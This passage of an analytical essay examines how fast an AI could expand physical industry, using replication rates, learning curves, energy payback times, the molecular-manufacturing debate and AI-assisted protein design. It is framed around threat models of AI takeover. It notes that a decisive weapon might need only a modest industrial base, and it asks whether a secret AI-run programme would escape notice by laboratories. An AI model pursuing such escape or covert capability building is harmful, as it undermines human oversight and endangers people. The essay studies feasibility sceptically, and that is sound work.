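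These examples show that complicated objects can copy themselves in days out of common materials. But laboratory fruit flies, which can double their numbers in a day, eat food that people have grown and prepared, and the fields that supply their sugar don't double that fast. xAI's doubling in Memphis also depended on outside suppliers.

Duckweed is a better example, since it collects its own energy and takes its materials from water and air. But it can only make more duckweed, while an industry that copies itself has to make a long list of different things. Binder's *The AI Industrial Explosion Part 5* (2026) starts with robots and computer chips, which need chip plants, refined silicon, machine tools and dies, and then adds energy, roads and bridges. Some of these are large, and making many of them requires temperatures or purities that no living cell could survive.

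Davidson and Hadshar acknowledge part of this problem. They write that fruit flies can't follow arbitrary instructions because there is no "fruit-fly-readable code". They suggest that artificial replicators could multiply by something like instinct, then stop under the right conditions and start building more complex machines. Or the replicators could take orders from an AI. Either design would need a good deal that flies lack. Twenty daily doublings would produce a million times as many small replicators in less than three weeks, but building complex machines, such as those in a steelworks, would take additional time.

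Small things copy faster partly because they have more surface for their volume. A cube with sides of length L has a surface of 6L² and a volume of L³, so its surface per unit of volume is 6/L. A cube a thousandth of a millimetre across therefore has a million times as much surface for its volume as one a metre across. If material enters through each patch of surface at the same rate, the smaller cube can take in its own weight a million times faster. Parts also have less far to travel inside it.

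The same geometry makes some industrial processes harder to shrink. A small furnace loses heat much faster for its size than a big one, which is part of why smelters are large. A power line has to be as long as the distance it covers, no matter how small the machines that build it are.

### Learning curves

In their other argument, Davidson and Hadshar apply a learning curve, like the one for Liberty ships, to robots. They assume that when robots cost half as much to make, their number grows twice as fast. The result depends on the initial doubling time, how much growth it takes to halve the cost, and how much growth the Earth has room for.

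Davidson and Hadshar use their estimate of about a year for the start. For the second step, they have no trustworthy data on robots. The investment firm ARK Invest says costs halve with every doubling, but doesn't provide its raw data. Studies of other industries give a wide range for the number of doublings needed, from 1 to 10 in chemicals and from 2 to 10 in energy, with 3 for the economy as a whole. Computer chips needed only 0.2, which Davidson and Hadshar call a famous outlier. They settle on a range of 1 to 5 doublings.

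If costs halve after every m doublings, and the number of robots has grown by a factor G, the doubling time is

T = T₀ × G^(−1/m)

where T₀ is the doubling time at the start. Davidson and Hadshar conclude that it would fall below a day before the Earth ran out of room. With T₀ at one year, the formula gives:

| Doublings needed to halve the cost (m) | After 333-fold growth | After million-fold growth | After billion-fold growth |
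|---|---|---|---|
| 5 (conservative) | 114 days | 23 days | 6 days |
| 3 (middle) | 53 days | 4 days | 9 hours |
| 1 (aggressive) | 1 day | 32 seconds | 0.03 seconds |

The aggressive row can't be right, because nobody could mine ore and turn it into a robot in 32 seconds. The curve has to flatten at some point, but the formula doesn't predict where. Even the middle row gives a doubling time below a day only if the number of robots grows about 50 million-fold.

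That much growth may not fit on the Earth. Binder estimates that solar panels covering all the world's land would supply about 6,000 terawatts. In *AI Industrial Takeoff Part 1* (2026), he assumes that a working robot uses about a kilowatt. If nothing else used electricity, that would be enough to run six trillion robots, about a million times the number of industrial robots in use now. Smaller or more efficient machines would allow more growth.

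Robots also can't multiply that far unless the rest of industry grows too. The world now uses about 18 terawatts of energy, so covering the land with solar panels would allow only 333-fold growth, or a little over eight doublings. Mines, smelters and power stations have already made much of the improvement that comes with experience. If they improve at the middle rate, their output would still take 53 days to double when the land ran out. Counting from today's small number of robots probably greatly overstates how much improvement is left in producing everything that robots are made from.

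The evidence for learning curves also covers much less growth than the calculation does. In the big shipyards, labour per Liberty ship fell by about 15 per cent with each doubling of cumulative output. At that rate it would halve after a little over four doublings, which is well within Davidson and Hadshar's range. But those yards had fewer than seven doublings in their first hundred ships, and the billion-fold column has 30. Chips kept improving over many more doublings, but mainly because engineers kept making the parts smaller, which isn't possible with a tonne of steel.

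Production can get cheaper without getting faster. The time needed to build a Liberty ship halved quickly and then hardly improved, while the labour each ship required kept falling. Similarly, a robot that costs half as much may still take just as long to build.

A superintelligence might learn more from each machine it builds than people do, or work out improvements before building anything, which would make the curve steeper. It would still run out of large improvements eventually. Forethought's *How Far Can AI Progress Before Hitting Effective Physical Limits?* similarly argues that real AI progress levels off, and could slow long before it reaches a physical limit, even though simple models of feedback predict infinite growth.

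### How quickly could an energy system copy itself?

In *The AI Industrial Explosion Part 4* (2026), Binder tries to find such a limit directly by asking how fast an energy supply could reproduce if engineers designed it for that purpose. He chooses energy because every physical process uses it and because, with current technology, the energy industries take longest to reproduce their own capital.

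The *energy payback time* is the time a power source needs to produce the energy that went into making it. If a solar panel takes 100 megajoules to make and produces 10 megajoules a day, its payback time is ten days. Even if all the panels' output went into making more panels, and nothing else limited production, the number of panels could grow by at most 10% a day, compounded continuously. Doubling would take at least ln 2 × 10 days, or about a week.

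Binder estimates that in an electrified economy with today's solar panels, the power industry's energy payback time is nearly 1.6 years. Much of that energy goes into making panels that can survive outdoors for 25 years. That durability would be wasted if the energy supply doubled every few months, so his design lasts one year. It uses a thin film that machines unroll along the ground and pin down with steel staples, much like the plastic sheeting farmers put over soil. Cheap iron batteries store power for the night.

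With storage and 1,000 kilometres of power lines, the payback time falls to about ten days, which by itself would allow doubling in a week. The factories that make the system also take energy to build, and counting them raises the minimum doubling time to 13 days. Delays in processing materials and building the factories raise it to 16 days. Across four versions of the design, the doubling time ranges from 9 to 23 days.

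Those figures are for factories that are all in one place. In a real supply chain, materials spend time being loaded, transported and stored, and each unit of energy invested in the system passes through two or three links in the chain before it becomes useful. Binder finds that even with a twelve-day delay at every link, the shortest doubling time would be between about ten days and a month.

Making materials more efficiently would improve on this only a little. Thermodynamics sets a minimum energy for turning ore into metal, and the best iron and aluminium plants already use only about twice that minimum, a ratio that decades of engineering have hardly changed. This is also a problem for the learning-curve argument, whose middle case has robots becoming a hundred times cheaper after a million-fold expansion. The energy needed for each kilogram of iron can at most halve, so most of the saving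 would have to come from using far less material, as Binder's film does.

The design is speculative. Binder worked it out with help from the AI model Claude. The design depends on a type of solar cell that nobody yet makes on a large scale, and on a battery catalyst that must last a year but has lasted only hundreds of hours in tests. He allows for "decades of engineering advances".

The 16-day limit also accounts only for energy. An economy can grow no faster than its slowest essential industry allows, and usually grows more slowly because its industries also have to supply one another. In Binder's figures for current technology, oil and gas extraction sets the tightest single limit, a doubling time of 28 days, but the whole economy takes about seven months to double. The gap is much smaller in the economy that runs on today's solar panels, where power alone would allow doubling in 13 months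 and the whole economy takes 17. Binder thinks mining and smelting probably wouldn't slow his fast-growing economy much. He is less sure about robots, vehicles and chips, because their long supply chains are harder to analyse from basic physics.

He doubts that biology offers a way around the limit. The fastest algae double every couple of hours, but they can't generate electricity, maintain a large, stable structure or send energy over long distances. Very small artificial machines that needed storage and power lines would face the same energy requirements for them. He writes that if the machines could do everything locally, without transport, energy requirements alone can't rule out doubling in several days.

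### How long could such growth last?

Space and heat limit how long an expansion could last more than how fast it could go. If energy use doubled every week, it would grow from 18 terawatts to the 6,000 that solar panels covering all the world's land could supply in about two months. Some materials would run short earlier. Binder finds that his design would use up known reserves of iodine and caesium at around 100 terawatts, less than three doublings from today. However, seawater contains more iodine, and other designs might not need caesium.

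Nearly all the energy that machines use ends up as heat. Solar panels mostly redirect sunlight that would have warmed the ground anyway, but nuclear power adds new heat. The Earth absorbs roughly 120,000 terawatts of sunlight, so 6,000 terawatts of nuclear power would add 5 per cent to that. The planet would have to warm by about three degrees to radiate the extra heat away, not counting knock-on effects on the climate. After between four and five more doublings, nuclear power would add as much heat as the Sun does.

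Even within these limits, eight doublings would give an AI an industrial base about 250 times the size of today's, and a decisive weapon might need far less than that.

### Lead times again

Even with plenty of energy, each new machine has a lead time before it can contribute. In the lead-time equation, g = r × exp(−g·L), doubling every week means that the growth rate g is ln 2 / 7, or about 0.099 a day. Solving for r, the rate at which capital produces its own value, gives the productivity that weekly doubling requires:

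| Lead time | Time in which capital must produce its own value |
|---|---|
| None | 10 days |
| 3 days | 7.5 days |
| 1 week | 5 days |
| 1 month | 12 hours |

With a lead time of a month, the economy becomes about 20 times larger between the start of work on a machine and its first day of use. The machines in use must therefore supply an economy 20 times their size, which means producing their own value about twice a day. American factories take about two years to produce their own value once. Shortening the lead time to a week cuts the required rate to a tenth, which is still nearly 150 times what those factories achieve.

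Doubling in days is therefore realistic only if lead times also fall to days, but advanced chips and new factories still take months. Binder's energy system avoids this problem because its parts are simple. Most of the steps take a few hours, and one of the main delays is waiting for the next sunrise. A robot has many more kinds of parts, and the essential part with the longest lead time can hold up the rest unless there are stocks of it. Stocks are little help in an economy that doubles every week, because those built up last month are tiny compared with this month's needs.

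### Possible eventually, or possible soon?

It may still be possible for production to double in days. Living things already do it, and industry could come close according to Binder's energy calculation. But the strong claim is about what an AI could do shortly after it appears, starting from the industry that exists now.

The biological comparison contains no timetable. In the summary of their note, Forethought's researchers write that there could "eventually" be tiny robots that replicate in a few days or weeks. Davidson and MacAskill return to the case for weekly doubling in the Forethought podcast *When will AI transform the physical world?*. Manufacturing with atomic precision is the last of the three phases they describe there, after AI-directed human labour and self-copying machines.

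Adding up the successively shorter doublings in the learning-curve calculation gives a timetable. Going from one doubling a year to one a week takes about (m / ln 2) × (1 − 1/52) years, which is 1.4 years in the aggressive case, 4.2 in the middle case and 7.1 in the conservative one. Binder's model adds a few years before that for the economy to reach annual doubling.

By that point in the middle case, the number of robots would have grown about 140,000-fold, from today's 5 million industrial robots to roughly 700 billion, or more than 80 for every person alive. On this argument, weekly doubling comes near the end of an industrial explosion, long after everyone has noticed it. Hanson also forecasts several years of visibly faster growth before the most extreme part.

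A superintelligence could, in principle, skip the intermediate generations of machines and design the final one by thought alone. But existing factories and laboratories would still have to build the first of those machines, with existing lead times.

Suppose the first new factory takes six months to build, and each generation of factories can build the next in half the time. It then takes almost a year before a factory can go up in less than a week. If each generation is ten times faster than the one before, it takes about six and a half months. Speeding up later generations even further would save little time, because the first factory accounts for six of those months.

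To finish in days, an AI would need a first generation that existing equipment can make quickly and that can build everything that follows. A steelworks would take too long to make, while fruit flies couldn't build what comes next. People who defend the strong claim usually look to molecule-sized machines to meet both requirements, because the first few would need very little material and might fit into an ordinary laboratory.

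## Is molecular manufacturing a plausible shortcut?

Molecular manufacturing, which means building products by placing atoms or molecules precisely, could combine the small size and fast copying of bacteria with the versatility of an industrial economy. Much of the case for the strong claim depends on it because no existing technology combines these traits.

For an AI to finish a project in a week this way, each of these questions would need the answer yes:

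- Possibility: do physics and chemistry allow such machines?
- Design: could an AI work out how to make them with few experiments?
- Speed: could it build the first ones, and enough copies, in days?

Most of the published debate is about possibility, and people often treat an answer to that question as an answer to all of them.

### Drexler's proposal

The engineer K. Eric Drexler popularised the word "nanotechnology" in his 1986 book *Engines of Creation* and made the detailed technical case for molecular manufacturing in *Nanosystems* (1992), which grew out of his doctoral thesis at MIT. He proposes nanofactories, machines about the size of a desktop computer or larger. Inside, very small devices would join molecules into parts, and larger devices would assemble those into bigger parts. Conveyors would move the parts, and computers would coordinate the process. The raw materials would be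 common elements such as carbon, oxygen and silicon.

Drexler expects these factories to be fast because their parts are small. An arm that is a million times shorter but moves at the same speed can complete each movement a million times as often. According to Open Philanthropy's *Risks from Atomically Precise Manufacturing* (2015), *Nanosystems* describes devices that would each carry out more than a million operations a second, and machinery that could double its own stock in under 10,000 seconds (about 2.8 hours).

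These two figures are consistent. If each operation places one atom, a device places 10 billion atoms in 10,000 seconds. The factory can therefore copy itself in that time if it contains no more than 10 billion atoms per device, counting the conveyors and everything else. That many carbon atoms would weigh about a fifth as much as a typical bacterium.

With a doubling time of 10,000 seconds, a microgram of machinery could grow to a tonne in 4.6 days and to a million tonnes in just under a week. This is the only published proposal with copying fast enough for the strong claim in its most extreme form. But reaching a million tonnes would use up the whole week on copying alone, and the factories would also need power. If a kilogram of product took 50 megajoules to make, roughly the electricity needed to smelt a kilogram of aluminium, the last doubling would require about 2.5 terawatts, well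 over half of the electricity the world now generates. An AI that needed only a few tonnes of machinery could avoid the power problem.

Drexler's factories also differ from the machines in Yudkowsky's 2022 scenario, which operate in the open air and gather their own materials and energy. Drexler wrote in 2003 that his design has "no swarms of roaming, replicating nanobots". A machine in the open has to do everything a factory does and also survive there, so proof that Drexler's factories could work would not show that Yudkowsky's machines could.

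### Smalley's objections

The best-known critic of the proposal was Richard Smalley, who shared the 1996 Nobel Prize in Chemistry. In 2001 he argued that a machine for placing atoms would need many tiny fingers to control them all, and that these fingers would be too fat to fit in the space and too sticky to release the atoms. *Chemical & Engineering News* published his later exchange of letters with Drexler as *Drexler and Smalley make the case for and against 'molecular assemblers'* (Baum, 2003).

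Drexler replied that he had never proposed such fingers. His machines would position whole reactive molecules, whose atoms would stay bonded together without being held. He pointed out that enzymes, which speed up reactions in cells, and ribosomes, which assemble proteins, also do precise chemistry without fingers.

Smalley then asked where the enzymes would come from. If the machine used real ones, he argued, it would need water and could make little beyond the materials of living things. It couldn't make steel or a crystal of silicon, for example. If it worked without water, it would depend on chemistry that nobody knew how to do. Drexler answered that his factories would contain no enzymes. Conveyors and arms would bring the molecules together, he said, and accurate positioning would prevent most unwanted reactions by keeping other molecules away.

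Smalley still objected that pushing two molecules together does produce a reaction, but usually the wrong one. He expected the reactions that would work reliably under mechanical control to make up "a very, very short list".

Neither man proved his case. Smalley's first objection was to a machine Drexler hadn't proposed, and he was too quick to assume that biological chemistry happens only in water. The US National Research Council's *Molecular Self-Assembly* (2006) notes that the protein complex that makes oxygen in photosynthesis doesn't operate in a watery environment. But Smalley's last objection was a good one, because Drexler had shown that positioning could help control reactions, but not that enough reactions would work to build a factory.

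Later sceptics mostly agree that Smalley didn't settle the matter. The physicist Richard Jones, who doubts Drexler's programme, writes in *Did Smalley deliver a killer blow to Drexlerian MNT?* (2004) that the exchange was not the decisive refutation sceptics had hoped for. Philip Moriarty, a physicist at the University of Nottingham who also criticises Drexler, says in IEEE Spectrum's *Research on Molecular Mechanosynthesis is Progressing Slowly* that Smalley raised other important criticisms but "misunderstood key aspects" of the idea. His main doubt is whether methods that might work for a few materials would extend to nearly all others.

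In another essay, *Molecular nanotechnology, Drexler and Nanosystems* (2004), Jones calls *Nanosystems* a careful book that does not obviously break any physical law. But he objects that it leaves many vital components as "black boxes", with a function but no worked-out design. He also thinks its supporters badly underestimate how strongly surfaces attract each other at the molecular scale and how constantly heat jostles everything. Both effects would cause the most trouble for machines like Yudkowsky's, which are meant to work in ordinary surroundings rather than in a cold vacuum.

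### The 2006 review

Drexler had asked for an independent scientific review, and the National Research Council published one in 2006 as part of a wider study that Congress had requested. The committee held a workshop with outside experts and found no specific technical flaw in Drexler's calculations. It said the calculations used accepted science, and it compared them to Tsiolkovsky's early work on rockets. But it found the proposal hard to evaluate because researchers had not demonstrated many of its key ideas in a laboratory.

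The committee concluded that the speed, error rate and energy efficiency such systems could eventually reach "cannot be reliably predicted at this time". It added that showing a structure would be stable doesn't show how to make it. It recommended funding experiments that could test the theory.

The share of machines built without mistakes depends heavily on the error rate. Suppose a machine has 10 billion atoms, each with a one in a billion chance of ending up in the wrong place. The average machine then has ten mistakes, and only about one in 22,000 has none. If the chance were one in a trillion, 99 per cent would have none. Drexler proposes including spare parts so that the machine can tolerate some failures, as computer designers do. That could work, but the number of spares needed depends on the error rate, which nobody has measured.

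Supporters took the review fairly well. A writer for the Foresight Institute, which Drexler co-founded, called it "quite good compared to previous reports out of DC" in *National Academies nanotechnology report calls for experimentation toward molecular manufacturing*.

### What had experiments achieved by 2023?

titotal, the computational physicist who criticised *That Alien Message*, looked into what had happened since. The most direct attempt to carry out the programme was the Nanofactory Collaboration, which two theorists, Robert Freitas and Ralph Merkle, led from the early 2000s. They planned to be assembling complex structures in bulk by 2023 and to have commercial nanofactories by 2030. titotal found about a dozen peer-reviewed papers from the project, all of them theoretical.

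Only one experimental group joined, Moriarty's in Nottingham. Moriarty told titotal that his group had spent ten months trying to work with diamond, the material at the centre of the plans, and got no more than a few blurred images of its surface. Without clear images, they couldn't check whether they had placed an atom correctly. The group then switched to silicon and managed to flip a tiny mechanical switch, which was a real achievement but didn't involve building anything.

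Moriarty also told titotal that 33 years after researchers at IBM first arranged individual atoms, nobody had built even a crude three-dimensional structure with the same kind of microscope. Experimenters could slide atoms across a surface, but reliably picking one up and putting it down was much harder. He thought the world was a very long way from Yudkowsky's scenario.

titotal guessed that nanofactories were at least 60 years away at the current rate of research, if they were possible at all. Past forecasts had been much too optimistic: in 1999 Yudkowsky himself expected the technology by 2010. titotal thought AI would speed up some of the calculations and some of the microscope work, but that people would still have to prepare samples, wait for equipment and find out why the last experiment had failed.

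A commenter objected, largely correctly, that we can infer little from this about a superintelligence. titotal limited the analysis to roughly the next decade and assumed no rapid self-improvement by AI. The sixty-year forecast is also for a small, badly funded field. Its slow progress is weak evidence about what a much larger and cleverer effort could do, though the reasons for that slowness may still matter. More researchers in Nottingham might have tried silicon sooner, but the surface of diamond would have been just as hard to image.

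### Why is it so hard to simulate?

An AI that could simulate these machines accurately would need far fewer experiments. The basic laws of quantum mechanics are well known, and they describe how electrons behave, which determines which atoms join together. The difficulty is the amount of calculation needed to apply these laws to a whole machine.

Electrons repel one another, so where one is likely to be depends on where all the others are. Describing a single electron on a coarse grid with ten points in each direction takes 1,000 numbers. Describing two electrons takes a number for every combination of their positions, or a million in total, and describing N electrons takes 1,000^N. A water molecule has only ten electrons, but describing them this way would take 10^30 numbers, far more than all the world's computers could store.

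Chemists therefore use approximations. The cheaper ones treat each electron as if it responded mainly to the average effect of the others, and the cost of a typical method grows as the cube of the number of electrons. More accurate methods keep track of more of the detailed interactions, and for some of them the cost grows as the seventh power:

| How cost grows | Cost of doubling the system | Largest increase in size with 1,000 times more computing |
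|---|---|---|
| N³ | 8 times | 10 times |
| N⁴ | 16 times | 5.6 times |
| N⁷ | 128 times | 2.7 times |

Simulating how molecules move takes even more computation, because the computer has to repeat the calculation about every femtosecond (a millionth of a billionth of a second) of simulated time. Simulating a millisecond takes about a trillion steps.

Simulation methods that need less computing power can be wrong about whether a tool would work. titotal describes a paper from the Nanofactory Collaboration in which a simulated tool failed to leave its cargo on the surface four times out of five. A later paper used a more advanced simulation, and the tool succeeded every time. Without an experiment, nobody could be sure which simulation was right.

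In a comment on titotal's work, the head of a company trying to develop molecular nanotechnology argues that an AI could not possibly invent it quickly, because existing simulations aren't accurate enough to find reactions that work and even a machine would need years of difficult laboratory work. The argument deserves some weight because the commenter believes the technology is possible and is trying to build it. But the commenter also overstates the difficulty, claiming that helium is the largest thing anyone could simulate with a method whose computing time grows as the seventh power of the system's size. Chemists routinely use such a method on molecules of a dozen atoms or more.

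Another commenter replied that protein folding is also extremely hard in the worst case, yet AI learned to predict it well, so a superintelligence might find similar shortcuts. The head of the company answered that nobody has measured the parts of a nanofactory, so an AI would have nothing like the protein structures that AlphaFold learned from. An AI could learn from simulations instead, but it would learn their errors and have no measurements to check them against.

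They also disagreed about a thought experiment in which 10,000 of the best engineers think for a billion years, with limited computing power and no useful experiments. One commenter gave the engineers a 40 per cent chance of designing the technology. The head of the company gave them no chance, and compared the task to guessing how many fingers someone is holding up behind their back.

That comparison is only partly fair. No one can work out the number of fingers by thought alone, but known laws determine how two molecules react, so in principle the engineers could calculate the answer. But they couldn't calculate whether a particular laboratory's sample was contaminated, or the shape of its microscope's tip on a given day. A superintelligence might therefore design much of a nanofactory from theory, especially the larger moving parts. The head of the company accepts that simple, fast models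 are good enough for big, stiff, slow parts. The steps that join molecules, and the first machines that perform them, would probably need repeated testing.

### Do living cells prove the point?

Living cells contain molecular machines that convert energy, process information and build other molecules very accurately. Jones agrees that these machines show some form of advanced nanotechnology is possible. But they only prove that soft machines can work, usually in water, and make a limited range of products. Nobody knows how to get from them to the stiff, dry machinery described in *Nanosystems*.

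Yudkowsky argues that engineers could do much better than cells. He describes proteins as folded spaghetti held together by static cling, and contrasts them with artificial machines whose parts would be "covalently bonded" throughout. Covalent bonds, in which atoms share electrons, can be about a hundred times stronger than the weak attractions that help a protein keep its shape.

titotal objected, in *Why Yudkowsky is wrong about covalently bonded equivalents*, that this is false as stated, because the backbone of every protein is a chain of covalent bonds. Some proteins also have covalent links between their folds, including the keratin in hair and horn. Yudkowsky replied that a structure is only as strong as its weakest joints, so steel beams held together with sticky tape are as weak as the tape. A protein engineer who joined the discussion called the static-cling description "obviously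 incorrect as a matter of fact", but thought it captured something important. The engineer expected a protein-like structure with strong bonds throughout to work in a wider range of temperatures and liquids.

titotal accepted that diamond is stronger than protein, but argued that enzymes work because they are flexible, and that many proteins can refold after heat has pulled them out of shape. Strength also caused some of the trouble in Nottingham. When the tip of a microscope is damaged on silicon, experimenters can often repair it by pressing it gently into the surface, but diamond is too hard for that.

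Yudkowsky argues that evolution didn't produce covalent machines, even if they would be much better, because it works through small changes, each of which usually has to be useful by itself. A wheel and a bearing are useless without each other, so evolution has rarely produced a freely rotating wheel (he knows of only three cases), but an engineer can design both parts at once.

This is a good reason not to treat the absence of diamond machines in nature as proof that they can't exist. But it also weakens the argument from living cells, because if evolution couldn't reach the machines Yudkowsky has in mind, cells aren't proof that those machines would work. Cells also evolved slowly, so they are no evidence that anyone could invent an alternative in a week.

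Defenders can also argue that the machines need not be made of diamond. titotal notes that far more materials are possible than any project has considered, and Drexler's supporters say his principles apply to many of them. The strong claim requires only one technology of comparable power, but an AI would still have to find out which material to use.

### Experiments in 2025 and 2026

Some of titotal's evidence is now out of date. In 2023 nobody in this field had placed carbon atoms on a surface by mechanical positioning. By mid-2026 experimenters had done it on silicon, using a scanning microscope in a new way.

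*Inverted-Mode Scanning Tunneling Microscopy for Atomically Precise Fabrication* (2025) described the approach that December and listed several unsolved problems, including making clean tools reliably, checking what a reaction had produced, and bringing a series of molecules to the same place. The last has since become less of an obstacle. Kirby (2026), in *Atomically precise mechanosynthesis of carbon structures on hydrogenated Si(100) by inverted-mode STM*, reported in May that pairs of carbon atoms could be placed at chosen sites and extended step by step into short chains. In June, *Towards Atom-by-Atom Fabrication* (2026), from the Canadian company CBN Nano Technologies, reported adding carbon atoms to a silicon surface and removing silicon atoms from it.

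AI has also started to help with the laboratory work. Researchers at Oak Ridge National Laboratory have developed an AI system that can manipulate individual molecules to build materials, according to AZoNano's *Scientists Train AI to Build Custom Quantum Materials Atom by Atom* (2026). Moriarty had suggested that machine learning could take over slow tasks such as positioning molecules.

Song Fengqi, a physicist at Nanjing University in China, expects atomic-scale manufacturing to become an industry within ten years (高, 2026, *专家共议原子级制造 10年内或将迎来产业发展新浪潮*). Other researchers at the same event expected AI and automation to speed up trial and error. But Song's forecast covers very thin materials and precise polishing as well as building with single atoms, so it isn't a forecast of nanofactories.

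Simulation is improving too. Chemists now train AI models on the results of slow quantum calculations, and the models can then make similar predictions much faster. The head of the nanotechnology company mentions one that was trained only on crystals and still did well on liquids and gases. This is some evidence that an AI could extend what it learns to unfamiliar chemistry, but someone still has to check the predictions for a new kind of machine against measurements.

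The new experiments make molecular manufacturing seem more possible than it did in 2023, and titotal's 60-year figure less reliable, since it assumed the old rate of research. They provide less evidence about whether an AI could skip experiments, because each advance was itself an experiment. They are also very far from factory scale. At one atom a second, a microscope would need more than 300 years to place the 10 billion atoms that each device in Drexler's factory would have to place in under three hours.

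### Could the first factory take days?

A nanofactory could copy itself in hours, but someone would have to build the first one, and Drexler doesn't expect anyone to do that directly. He suggests starting with soft machines that assemble themselves in liquid, using those to gain some control over where molecules go, and then building stiffer and more precise machines in stages. Jones told Open Philanthropy that he couldn't rule this route out, but he thought it was completely unclear how anyone would get from soft machines to hard ones.

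Drexler and Chris Phoenix, another supporter of molecular manufacturing, gave the shortest timetable of the five people Open Philanthropy interviewed. They thought a version powerful enough to change society might take less than a decade, given a lot of money and agreement on how to develop it. All of the interviewees' estimates assumed human researchers, so a superintelligence could presumably develop it faster.

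An AI could save the most time by designing the later tools before the earlier ones were ready, so that it had to wait only for the physical steps. But if the route had ten stages and each needed three one-day tests, the first factory would still take a month. To finish in two or three days, almost every stage would have to work the first time, and the equipment would have to complete several stages a day.

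The people Open Philanthropy spoke to also thought that someone watching the field closely would be very unlikely to miss dangerous capabilities approaching, unless the work took place in a secret programme like the Manhattan Project. An AI might run such a programme, but it would still need laboratories. Few laboratories have the right equipment, so the people who run them would have some chance of noticing.

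## How much faster has AI made biology?

Living cells can already copy themselves and make proteins from genetic instructions, while nobody has built a nanofactory that copies itself. People use cells as factories, and since 1982 people with diabetes have been able to inject human insulin made by bacteria. Biologists can also do a growing share of the design work on computers. So someone who thinks nanofactories are decades away might still expect an AI to get quick results from biology.

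Biology is a good place to measure how much AI speeds up physical work, because researchers have recorded how long the separate steps take. But cells can't make a steelworks or a computer chip, so very fast biology would support only part of the strong claim.

### The Covid-19 vaccines

Covid-19 vaccines show how unevenly a project can speed up. These are the dates for the vaccine that the American company Moderna developed with the US National Institutes of Health:

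| Date | Stage | Days elapsed |
|---|---|---|
| 11 January 2020 | Scientists publish the virus's genetic sequence | 0 |
| 13 January | Moderna and the institutes settle the design | 2 |
| 7 February | Moderna finishes the first batch for volunteers | 27 |
| 16 March | The first volunteer receives a dose | 65 |
| 27 July | The main trial begins | 198 |
| 16 November | The main trial gives its first result | 310 |
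| 18 December | US regulators authorise emergency use | 342 |

The design took two days, less than 1 per cent of the time to authorisation. If Moderna had started with a finished design on 11 January and every later step had taken just as long, authorisation would have come on 16 December instead of 18 December. The designers worked quickly because years of research on related viruses had already shown which protein to use and how to keep it in the right shape.

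Researchers spent much of the remaining time waiting for people's bodies to respond and for infections to happen. In the main trial, about 30,000 volunteers received either the vaccine or a placebo. The first result came after 95 cases of the disease, 90 of them in the placebo group. With ten times as many volunteers, 95 cases would have appeared in roughly a tenth of the time. But the volunteers had two injections 28 days apart, and the main analysis counted only cases that began at least 14 days after the second. The trial therefore needed at least six weeks, however many people took part.

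Some of the delay was meant to protect patients, but even an AI that ignored regulators would have to make its product and test it. Making the first batch alone took Moderna 25 days after it settled the design.

Manufacturing and delivering the vaccines took even longer than the trials. Governments paid companies to start production before anyone knew whether the vaccines worked, a gamble much like the Manhattan Project's. Moderna shipped about 807 million doses in 2021. By the end of that year, more than half the world's people had received at least one dose of a Covid-19 vaccine, but fewer than one in ten people in low-income countries had.

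This was still much faster than the previous record for developing a new vaccine, which was about four years. But most of the time saved came from money, earlier research and overlapping stages, and faster design could have saved very little more.

### Designing new proteins

Many medicines work by sticking to a particular protein in the body. Small proteins that do this are called binders, and designing one from scratch for a target protein used to take specialists weeks or months. According to Anthropic's *How Claude is accelerating protein design and analytical chemistry* (2026), two of the company's Claude models succeeded in designing binders for 14 of 15 targets, in sessions lasting one or two days.

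Anthropic's staff gave the models a long prompt and access to existing specialist software, then left them to work almost entirely alone. Each two-day session could use up to 12,500 hours of processing on Nvidia's H100 chips, equivalent to about 260 chips running throughout. Outside companies made and tested 1,320 designs, and 354 (27 per cent) bound to their targets. Anthropic gives 10 to 15 per cent as typical. For one protein from a public competition, 40 per cent of a Claude model's designs bound, compared with 3.7 per cent of the competitors'.

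But laboratory tests still take weeks. Suppose design used to take six weeks and testing took three. Cutting design to two days shortens the project from 63 days to 23, which is less than three times faster.

OpenAI's *GPT-6 models demonstrate intrinsic protein-design capabilities*, published in November, describes models that design proteins themselves by reasoning and writing code, whereas Claude had operated specialist programs. According to 凤凰网's *OpenAI称GPT-6可独立设计蛋白质结构* (2026), a Chinese news report, GPT-6.2 designed the shapes of binders for five targets, while specialist models supplied the amino-acid sequences and chose which designs to test. Of the 322 designs tested in the laboratory, 35 (10.9 per cent) bound, with at least one success for every target.

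The original paper on a leading specialist model reported 19 per cent. Separate teams ran the two tests, so the comparison is rough, but it is impressive that a general-purpose model came so close.

The GPT-6 models did much better when they started from proteins that already worked than when they started from scratch. They redesigned the binding loops of six small antibodies, and 128 of the 182 new versions (70 per cent) bound their targets. In a similar test based on five antibodies used as medicines, 179 of 272 redesigned fragments (66 per cent) still bound.

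These success rates bear on the premise that an AI's designs would work after few trials. If each design has a chance p of working, and designs succeed or fail independently, the chance that at least one of n works is

1 − (1 − p)^n

If each design has a 10.9 per cent chance of success, thirty designs give a 97 per cent chance of at least one success. A laboratory can test all thirty at once, so a low success rate doesn't have to mean many rounds of testing.

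Testing many candidates matters much more when a device needs several new parts that all have to work. If it needed five new proteins, the chance of finding all five would be about one in 65,000 with one candidate for each, and about 85 per cent with thirty. Someone would then have to test whether the five worked together.

Real designs don't fail independently of one another. None of the 90 designs Claude produced for one bacterial protein was a confirmed success. If each design had independently had the campaign's average chance of binding, the chance of 90 failures would have been less than one in a trillion. The protein's smooth surface leaves a binder very little to grip, so another 90 designs of the same kind would probably have failed too.

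Some of the other results were hard to predict. The weaker of the two Claude models succeeded on a target that several expert groups have struggled with, while the stronger one failed, and Anthropic doesn't know why. Tests on a sixteenth target were inconclusive because the protein clumped. An AI may eventually predict more of these problems, but for now people find them in the laboratory.

Better scores on computer benchmarks don't necessarily mean better proteins. On one benchmark, 43.7 per cent of designs from OpenAI's newest internal model met the criteria, compared with 27.8 per cent from the specialist model, but the new model's designs still need laboratory tests. Writing about an earlier protein model, OpenAI acknowledged that such benchmarks are "often of limited value", because it is unclear whether higher scores make a model more useful in practice.

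### A search that took less than a day

AI can also speed up discovery in existing data. Anthropic's *Claude discovers a novel enzyme system with CRISPR-like repeats* (September 2026) reports that Claude found an unusual pattern in the DNA of viruses that infect bacteria. Claude's task was to search a database of 1.9 billion groups of proteins for new systems built around a family of enzymes that copy RNA into DNA.

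*Claude found a CRISPR-like enzyme system, and its job is still unknown* (Constantin, 2026) describes an enzyme search that AI agents ran for 21.5 hours without human input, across 949 sessions. One agent carried out each task and another reviewed it. The agents found about 200,000 groups of the enzymes and sent 19 reports to people for review.

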